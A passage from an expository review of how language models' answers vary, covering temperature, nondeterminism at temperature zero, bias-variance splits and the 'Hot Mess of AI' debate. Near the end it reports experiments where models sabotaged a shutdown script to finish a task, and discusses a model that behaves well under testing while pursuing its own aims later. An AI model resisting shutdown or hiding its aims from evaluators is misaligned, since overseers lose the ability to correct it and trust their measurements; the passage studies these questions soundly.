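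Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the clearest effect. In six pairs of tuned and untuned models, the tuned ones considered fewer answers, switched between them less often, settled on one earlier and were more accurate. Larger models tended to differ from smaller ones in the same ways, but less consistently.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 in four models on GSM8K. At the higher temperature, the models spread their probability over more answers and settled on one later. Accuracy did not change in the same direction for every model. If temperature only added noise around a preference for the correct answer, raising it should have lowered accuracy in all four. Under the mixture formula, accuracy can rise or fall, because a higher temperature can shift probability towards right or wrong answers depending on where the less probable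 paths lead. Four models are too few to show how often each happens.

### What one answer per question conceals

Estimating an answer distribution takes many samples. If an answer has a probability of 60%, its share among 16 samples has a standard error of 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 samples and 1.5 for 1,000. Bigelow and colleagues confirmed that the error for real continuations falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. They could use fewer samples by pooling neighbouring points on the same path, since the distribution rarely changes between them.

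Finding the most probable answer can be cheap or very expensive, depending on the gap Δ between the top two. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that if the correct answer is the most probable, a vote returns it with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of samples is at least

2 log(1/δ) / Δ²

For 95% reliability, this gives 150 samples when the gap is 20 percentage points and about 15,000 when it is 2. The bound is cautious (65 samples were enough in the example above), but the number needed does grow in proportion to 1/Δ². A researcher who doesn't know the gap beforehand needs even more samples to be sure. *BARS* (2026), which proposes a rule for deciding when to stop sampling, reports that guaranteeing the majority answer takes 100 to 1,000 times as many samples as an ordinary vote on a fixed budget.

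Most benchmarks collect far fewer answers per question, often only one. That is enough to estimate average accuracy, but not to tell whether a model errs occasionally on every question or consistently on some. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each four-option question correctly, and another always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails the rest. With one answer per question, both score about 60% and get a fitted β of 1.50, although only the first behaves like a chooser with that β. Taking the most common of many answers to each question would raise the first model's accuracy to 100% and leave the second's at 60%.

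Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) show in *Which Answers Agree?* that recording only whether each repeated attempt was right generally isn't enough to determine how accurate a vote among the attempts would be. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%, a vote over many attempts will fail. If the 60% is instead spread evenly over six wrong answers, the vote will succeed. The records of right and wrong look the same in both cases, so researchers who want to test a noise model need to keep the answers themselves.

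A single greedy answer gives even less information. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to evaluating models this way because it reduces all the paths a model might take to one. In the running example, greedy decoding returns the wrong answer, 12, every time the researcher asks the question. The benchmark would record a consistent failure on a problem that the model solves in 60% of its attempts at T = 1.

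## Errors that remain at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same answer. The model's errors would then occur on a fixed set of prompts, and asking again would not reveal them because the answer would not change.

Under the Boltzmann rule, a chooser with infinite β is never wrong if the correct answer has the highest utility. Setting a language model's temperature to zero removes some errors but makes the model repeat others every time. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature zero, with the average of many samples at T = 1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% of HumanEval's programming problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, it scored slightly lower with greedy decoding,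 at 47.8% against 50.7%. Qwen2-7B answered one arithmetic question correctly with greedy decoding but got it wrong in 89% of 128 samples, the reverse of the earlier example with the answers 12 and 18.

At higher temperatures, someone without the answer key can repeat a question and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models every MMLU-Redux question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if the model gave the same letter at least nine times. At T = 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on half the questions, and 86% of those answers were correct, compared with 62% of its answers overall. Llama-3.3-70B at T = 0.3 was consistent on 98% of the questions, but 81% of those answers were correct, no better than its overall accuracy, so consistency didn't help show which answers to trust.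 At T = 0, every model would in theory be perfectly consistent, so repeating a question would not help reveal errors.

### Why identical prompts can still get different answers

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. The explanation starts with floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. The resulting rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

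Rounding alone would produce the same slightly wrong result every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the variation mainly to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which an individual user cannot see or control. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that outputs can also change when a server reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt, even if it handles only one request at a time.

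Many large models also use expert routing, in which a small network called the router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token, and this can alter later calculations by much more than the original rounding error. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can process from each batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's.

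Thinking Machines Lab measured the variation by asking Qwen3-235B, a model with expert routing, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. The model wrote 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 responses identical, so routing was not a separate source of randomness in this set-up.

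Differences this small change the output only where the top two logits are nearly tied. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats. TinyLlama produced different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 maths prompts. The median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where those texts diverged, and 5.9 at matched points in texts that agreed.

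Du and colleagues put the typical rounding disturbance at about 0.026 per logit. Gumbel noise with that standard deviation corresponds to sampling at a temperature of roughly 0.02. They cite Messina and Scotta's proposal to describe such effects as a "background temperature". The comparison is only rough, because sampling draws fresh noise for every token, while a rounding difference recurs whenever the same hardware processes the same batch in the same way.

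Switching formats often changes only the wording. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs in both formats, only 26.2% of the texts matched exactly, but 97.6% of the pairs had the same test result. On GSM8K maths problems, however, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct for 19% of prompts. Fu (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that token probabilities also vary from run to run, except when they are close to 0 or 1. Researchers who read preferences from token probabilities therefore have some measurement error even without sampling.

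The effect on benchmark scores can be large. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks at T = 0 and found that accuracy differed by up to 15 points between runs. On 100 college maths questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of the questions, and answered 44% correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Llama-3-8B gave identical results each time when the researchers ran it on their own computers without the usual speed optimisations. Longer outputs varied more, as expected if each extra token is another chance of a near tie.

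### What providers offer now

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, now have deterministic or batch-invariant modes (*MarginGate*, 2026). These modes are slower. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), the server's output fell by 56% when one request that needed determinism was added to ten that did not, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines.

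Commercial services offer much less control. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services. The models judged whether documents about a medical device satisfied a requirement. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each of the 14 combinations of model and service, five times a day for two days. None reproduced its full output on every prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict.

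Much of that variation could have come from ordinary sampling. The GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models did not accept a temperature of zero and ran at their default settings, and according to Google's documentation, its models ignore the temperature field. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at a temperature of zero without reasoning first. On the first day, its verdict changed on four of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

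Suzuki also ran Gemma 4 31B on a private server in batch-invariant mode, and all 700 outputs were identical. With eight senders making simultaneous requests, turning that mode off changed the verdict on five of the 70 prompts. The mode made the run 18% longer. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can therefore study a fixed function, but they can't even turn sampling off for many of the newest commercial models.

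### Errors with a systematic cause

Removing all of this variation would make a model's answers repeatable but not necessarily correct. Some errors recur because the wrong answer has the higher logit for a reason unrelated to chance.

A model can keep making errors at temperature zero because it favours a particular position or label. Gemma 4 31B, for example, tends to pick the first move listed in Foster's matching-pennies game. If a model picks the first option whenever it doesn't know the answer on a multiple-choice benchmark, it will get those questions right only when the correct answer is listed first.

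Another reason is that a wrong answer may be a more common piece of text than the right one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode messages written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. Models have improved greatly at ciphers since then, but the experiment shows that a model trained to predict text can favour a probable sentence over the one the rule produces.

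False beliefs are harder to isolate, because researchers see only the answers. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, posing each version of a problem five times at a requested temperature of zero. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models varied their answers more. On the hardest problem, only 0.3% of attempts were right. The models may all share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

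Models can also misread an image. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested three frontier models on interactive visual puzzles and sorted their 380 failures by the first decisive mistake. In 152 of them, or 40%, the model misjudged size, distance or another aspect of depth in a flat image. For example, one model had to rank glasses by how much water they held, and it put the nearest glass first because it looked largest.

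Models often fail on the same images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all the models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, failed on the same 61.8% of the counting questions. If each model made only occasional random slips, their errors would rarely overlap this much. The overlap suggests that the models share a limitation, which repeating the question or asking another model would probably not reveal.

### Humanity's First Exam

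*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), provides the most direct evidence on how often the best models fail at easy tasks. It contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related ones, each developed from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in at least one of four attempts. The results therefore do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

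Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text, as expected if the model misread the image before it began to reason.

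A fall like this would happen even if errors were independent. If a model is right 97% of the time and answers each of four questions four times, independent errors would leave at least one wrong answer in 39% of families. The best five models failed about 14% of families on average, which suggests that their errors were concentrated in particular families. But each of these models got at least one correct answer in every family, so the errors did not come from tasks it could never do. The combined score can't show how many errors were random and how many recurred whenever the model saw a particular variant.

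### What can stand in for randomness

With sampling off, the model gives one answer to each prompt, so its choice probabilities are all 0 or 1. To fit a finite β, a researcher has to vary the wording, the order of the options, the worked examples placed before the question, or the questions themselves. The fitted noise then depends on which of these the researcher varies.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions. At T = 0, a model answers 70 of them correctly whatever order the options are in. On another 20 it always picks the first option, which is correct for five of them. On each of the last ten it picks the same wrong answer wherever that answer appears. Its accuracy is 75%.

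| What varies | Accuracy | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompts again) | 100% on 75 questions, 0% on 25 | Infinite on 75, minus infinity on 25 |
| Position of the options | 100% on 70, 25% on 20, 0% on 10 | Infinite on 70, zero on 20, minus infinity on 10 |
| Which question is drawn | 75% for a question drawn at random | 2.20 |

The model follows a simple rule on all 20 questions, but changing the order makes it look like a random guesser. Drawing questions at random gives a moderate β of 2.20, although the model is not moderately noisy on any single question. Here β describes the mixture of questions on the test, so a test with more of the ten hard questions would give a lower β for the same model.

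Rewording can shift the average as well as the spread. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each economics problem. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The passage barely affected how consistent the answers were from run to run, so repeating the prompt would not have revealed the drop in accuracy. Asking for a complete explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points.

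In a standard random utility model, the disturbances have the same distribution for every option, so the best option stays the most likely choice. An irrelevant passage that pushes almost every language model away from the correct answer violates this assumption. A researcher who includes such passages among the rewordings will fit a lower β than one who only swaps synonyms, and neither estimate measures the model's true noise level.

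The precision of a benchmark score depends on how much results vary between questions, and turning sampling off can increase that variation. *GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's warning about this, with an example of true-or-false questions that the model answers in a single token. Suppose that, at T = 1, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At T = 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. A researcher who can average many samples per question at T = 1 would need three times as many questions at T = 0 for the same precision.

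The average score can change too. If the frequency of questions rises in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, expected accuracy is 2/3 at T = 1 and 3/4 at T = 0. The model's underlying probabilities are the same at both settings, but greedy decoding always chooses a correct answer that has a 51% probability, while sampling at T = 1 chooses it 51% of the time.

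## Splitting errors into bias and variance

The Boltzmann rule can describe a model that usually gives the right answer and sometimes makes a mistake, but not one that repeats the same mistake. The bias–variance decomposition splits a model's error into the part that recurs on every attempt (bias) and the part that changes between attempts (variance). Statisticians usually apply it to a training method, by training many models and comparing their predictions. To study a single trained language model, researchers instead average over many attempts at the same question.

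Write the answer key as a list y, with 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other option, and write each attempt as a list f, with 1 for the option the model chose. Let m be the average of f over all attempts, so that each entry of m is the share of attempts that chose that option. Then

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − m‖² + average of ‖f − m‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The left side is the error, the first term on the right is the squared bias, and the last term is the variance. A correct attempt has an error of 0. A wrong one has an error of 2, because two entries are each off by 1.

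| Answers to one question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise one wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the last row, m has entries of 0.9 and 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Nine attempts in ten are at a squared distance of 0.02 from m, and the tenth is at a squared distance of 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18.

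The variance also equals the probability that two attempts give different answers, so it depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as how many there are. If a model is right 40% of the time, the variance is 0.48 when all its wrong answers are the same and 0.78 when they are spread evenly over six wrong options.

Two models with the same accuracy on a test, and so the same fitted β, can have different amounts of bias and variance. Suppose one model always gets the same half of the questions right and gives the same wrong answer to each of the others every time. A second model chooses at random on every question, with equal probability, between the right answer and one wrong option. Both have an average error of 1, but the first model's error is all bias, while the second's is half bias and half variance.

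### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the decomposition in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether AI systems fail because they consistently pursue a wrong goal or because their behaviour serves no consistent goal. They call the second case being a hot mess.

For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version. An attempt can now spread probability over several options, and its error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. The decomposition becomes

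average error = KL(y ‖ g) + average of KL(g ‖ f)

where the first term is the bias and the second the variance. The central prediction g is a geometric mean. To find it, average the logarithms of each option's probability over the attempts, take the exponential, and rescale so that the results add up to 1.

For example, suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on half of its attempts and 0.5 on the other half. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for the correct option and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for the other, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to sum to 1. The average error is 0.399 and the bias is −log 0.75 = 0.288, so the variance is 0.112.

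Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 28% in this example. For a whole test, they add up the variance over all questions and divide by the total error. The score ranges from 0, when every error is the same on each attempt, to 1, when all of the error is variance.

They ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 answers per question, which was about when their estimates settled. For GPQA and 5,700 MMLU questions, they drew ten random sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each. They also used safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals, and SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks.

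Each SWE-bench attempt produced a list of the unit tests that the model's code passed. A test that passes in 24 of 30 attempts adds 0.04 to the squared bias and 0.16 to the variance, before averaging over tests. A test that never passes adds 1 to the squared bias and 0 to the variance.

Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same task. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and those at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

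The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions.

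Combining attempts reduced error-incoherence, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias did not change. For a question with a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance to 0.016 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 3%. Combining attempts is hard for an agent whose actions can't be undone. A larger reasoning budget also lowered error-incoherence slightly, except for Sonnet 4.

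### The split depends on what researchers vary

The same behaviour can count as bias or variance, depending on what changes between attempts. If a model at temperature zero always picks the first of four options and their order is fixed, its answer never changes, so the variance is 0 and any error is bias. If the options are rotated so that the correct one takes each position equally often, the model is right a quarter of the time and chooses each option equally often. Its error is then 1.5, with a squared bias of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75. Computing the split separately for each order and then averaging gives the same total error, but all of it is bias. Pooling the orders therefore raises error-incoherence from 0 to 50% without any change in the model.

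The worked examples in a prompt have the same effect. Hägele and colleagues used ten sets of them for GPQA and MMLU, so some of the variance there comes from the choice of examples. On the safety questions and SWE-bench, they only resampled. The figures for different tasks are therefore not strictly comparable.

Prompt wording also affects the split between bias and variance. The irrelevant passage that Akimitsu added to economics problems made many more answers wrong but left them about as consistent from run to run. It also cut the share of attempts with sound written reasoning from 58% to 46%. A researcher who included the passage in every prompt would count most of the extra error as bias. If the researcher included it in half of the prompts and pooled the results, part of that error would count as variance.

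*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the pooling matters. It asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for instance neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat, and sampled 20 answers to each version. It then split the entropy of the pooled answers into variation within versions and differences between them. Where a model's answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was within versions. The test used short questions with cues that should not affect the answer, and the result may not hold for option order or worked examples.

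Temperature also affects the split. In the earlier example with the answers 12 and 18, variance makes up 60% of the squared error at T = 1, 43% at T = 0.5, and none of it at T = 0, where the model always gives the wrong answer.

In one experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimisation algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They ran these networks without sampling, at temperature zero, from 4,096 starting points and measured how the final positions differed from the target. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. This variance is between starting points, since each network would end in the same place every time it began from the same point. The experiment is therefore closer to asking a language model different questions than to asking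 it the same question repeatedly.

### Why higher accuracy can raise the score

In the first table, the variance share equals the accuracy in every row. This happens whenever a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same. If the model is right with probability p, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p), so the share is p. When a model improves from 50% to 90% on such a question, its variance share also rises from 50% to 90%, even though its answers become more consistent.

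Graham and colleagues show that this problem is worse in the logarithmic version when each answer is a single letter. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the calculation adds 10⁻¹² to every probability before rescaling, which gives a wrong letter an error of about 27.6. The geometric mean puts almost all its probability on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is only slightly ahead. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and nearly all of the error counts as variance.

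They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code. The last column below shows the results of the squared-error formula for the same answers.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers, by option | Error-incoherence (logarithmic) | Variance share (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 and 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 and 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
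| 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times in nine gets the maximum score for incoherence, higher than one that guesses at random.

For a whole test, the logarithmic measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
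|---|---|---|
| Questions always wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Questions usually right | 20, right 7 times in 10 | 20, right 8 times in 10 |
| Questions always right | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 260 | 90 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 60 | 40 |
| Approximate error-incoherence | 23% | 44% |

The larger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is almost twice as high because it has learned to answer 15 questions that the smaller one always got wrong.

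Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with model size. They reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including the entropy of the answers and how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

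The two sets of results are compatible. Hägele and colleagues also found that variance falls as models get larger, and error-incoherence describes the makeup of the remaining error, not its amount. Variance itself is the better measure of whether larger models behave more consistently, and it suggests that they do.

The finding about reasoning length holds up better against this criticism. Error-incoherence was highest on the questions models reasoned about for longest. Models were also less accurate on those questions, so if accuracy explained this result, error-incoherence should have been lowest there. The frontier models in that comparison also gave a probability for each option, so the formula for single-letter answers doesn't apply to them directly.

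The cause of the effect is less certain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of a question's options than a short one. Answers would then vary more across longer attempts because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* instead suggests that models may lose track of important information during long tasks, and proposes repeating that information just before the decision to see whether the errors disappear.

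Wrong answer keys could explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions. The decomposition assumes the key is always right, so a model that consistently gives the true answer to a mislabelled question appears to have a large bias. As models get better at easy questions, such cases may make up more of their remaining errors.

### Whether variance is evidence about goals

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing a stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected mostly to drawing conclusions about goals from benchmark errors.

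*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model's error-incoherence is close to 1, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude from this that it won't coherently work against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model hadn't been trained to pursue would differ between runs and over time.

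That reply assumes that benchmark errors and the pursuit of unintended goals have similar causes, which there is good reason to doubt. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a misconception, not a wrong goal. RobertM makes this point about the small networks trained to imitate an optimiser, arguing that their bias reflects the limits of their ability. If high bias on such tasks isn't evidence that a model has a wrong goal, then low bias is weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

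The two also disagreed about a model that deliberately behaves well during tests and pursues its own aims later. Sohl-Dickstein argued that its failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true if researchers measure the behaviour after the model has stopped pretending. But as RobertM told another commenter on the post, such a model would look friendly while they were measuring it. On GPQA it might do its best and make ordinary mistakes, so researchers could learn nothing about its aims from its error-incoherence.

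In the same discussion, David Johnston gave a better argument for a link between variance and goals. A highly capable agent with the wrong objective usually has no reason to choose at random, so its failures should be consistent. If the failures of very capable models are mostly variance, that counts against the theory that AI systems learn to pursue goals competently before they learn the right goals. Johnston called the experiments extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems fair.

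A commenter objected that choosing at random is sometimes the best policy. In matching pennies, for example, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy varies their moves, and a measure of consistency would count this skilled play as noise.

Answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model is indifferent. Graham and colleagues point to experiments in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The models mostly stopped resisting when the prompt made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Hägele and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose it as one of the most variable cases in the dataset. The switching could reflect confused goals, but it could equally mean that the model had no strong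 preference or read the question in two ways.

To reduce these problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is all right to drive after four beers. They sampled 20 free-form answers to each question and had Claude Opus 4.8 group them into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, had an average entropy of 0.06, equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on insecure code had an entropy of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked to describe itself, this version gave 20 answers that fell into five incompatible identities.

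Here the variance is evidence about goals and character. This model's account of itself changes from one attempt to the next, so it would be misleading to say it has one stable persona with one set of aims. Part of the inconsistency may come from general damage, because the extra training also lowered its GSM8K score by 16 points. The ordinary models' low scores are less informative, because Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. They also turned reasoning off or kept it low, so the results provide little evidence about long reasoning.

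Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism of *The Hot Mess of AI*. One of them agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, pointing out that two of its three settings showed a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. Those two are the experiment with small networks and a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither is strong evidence about how language models change with size. The revised blog post describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and the effect of reasoning length as the most robust finding.

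Hägele and colleagues also allow that models may fail consistently. They divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. They think their tasks involved little of the second part. But they expect it to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model will pursue the mistaken objective more reliably.

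### Evidence from other models

Studies of other models have used different measures, and several point towards bias. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 answers per question on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When a majority vote failed, they found that the wrong answers often all agreed. This agreement was stronger in larger models and in those built for reasoning. Part of it comes from looking only at questions where the vote failed, because scattered wrong answers rarely win a vote, but that doesn't obviously explain why agreement was stronger in larger models.

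Shen and Yao also asked models to answer first without reasoning and then with it. After reasoning in full, Qwen3-8B repeated 62% of its initial wrong answers on MuSR, a set of puzzles based on short stories, and 26% on MMLU-Pro. How well reasoning corrects mistakes evidently depends on the task.

These results are compatible with high error-incoherence. Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers agree with each other and leave fewer questions where its most common answer is wrong. In the logarithmic version, an error on a question the model usually gets right counts as variance, even if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it errs.

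*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, compares errors on two sets of documents written for the same question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to make an error on the second set when it got the first wrong as when it got the first right. The ratio ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation.

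A model's errors can cluster on the same questions even when it holds no false beliefs, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of error on a tenth of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest, with every attempt independent. A wrong answer on the second attempt at a question is then about 12 times as likely after a wrong first answer as after a right one, although the model gets no question wrong every time. To tell a false belief from random error, researchers would need many attempts at each question.

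## Choice patterns that no single ranking plus noise can produce

Bias and variance describe repeated answers to a single question. The Boltzmann rule also constrains how answers to different questions can relate to each other, and researchers can test those constraints without knowing the correct answers.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C.

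In the example from the first section, someone picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time. The table shows which conditions hold at different rates of picking A over C.

| A over C | Boltzmann rule | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.7% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 80% | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 60% | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

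Strong transitivity holds whenever the noise on each option's utility is independent and has the same distribution. The probability of choosing one option over another then depends only on the gap between their utilities, and never falls as the gap grows. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. If neither of those is negative, the gap between A and C is at least as large as each of them, so the probability of choosing A over C is at least as high as that of choosing A over B or B over C. This argument works for any shape of noise, including the Boltzmann rule's and that of Thurstone's model with a single variance.

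Strong transitivity can fail if some options are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and normal noise with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. A Thurstonian chooser then picks A over B 63% of the time, B over C almost always, and A over C 75% of the time. Strong transitivity would require it to pick A over C almost always. Weak transitivity still holds in any Thurstonian model with independent normal noise, because the option with the higher mean wins at least half the time whatever the variances.

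The assumption of normal noise matters here, because independent noise with a differently shaped distribution for each option can break even weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose one die has the faces 2, 4 and 9, a second has 1, 6 and 8, and a third has 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third five times in nine, and the third beats the first five times in nine.

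A violation of strong transitivity therefore rules out the Boltzmann rule for every set of utilities and every β, but the choices could still come from a single ranking plus noise. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted in *Utility Engineering*, for example, can produce such violations because it gives each outcome its own variance.

A chooser with several rankings can also break the weak form. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C on a third of its attempts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Each attempt is consistent, but the totals form a cycle. Condorcet described the same paradox in majority voting in 1785.

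Even mixtures of rankings have limits. If 90% of attempts rank A over B and 90% rank B over C, then at least 80% do both, and all of those rank A over C. So for any mixture of rankings,

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

Some researchers define random utility broadly enough to include all such mixtures, letting the noise terms differ between options and depend on each other. Others use the term only when the noise is independent and identically distributed across options. A result can therefore reject random utility in the narrow sense without rejecting it in the broad sense.

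### Evidence for several rankings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The last task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected human answers to the same questions.

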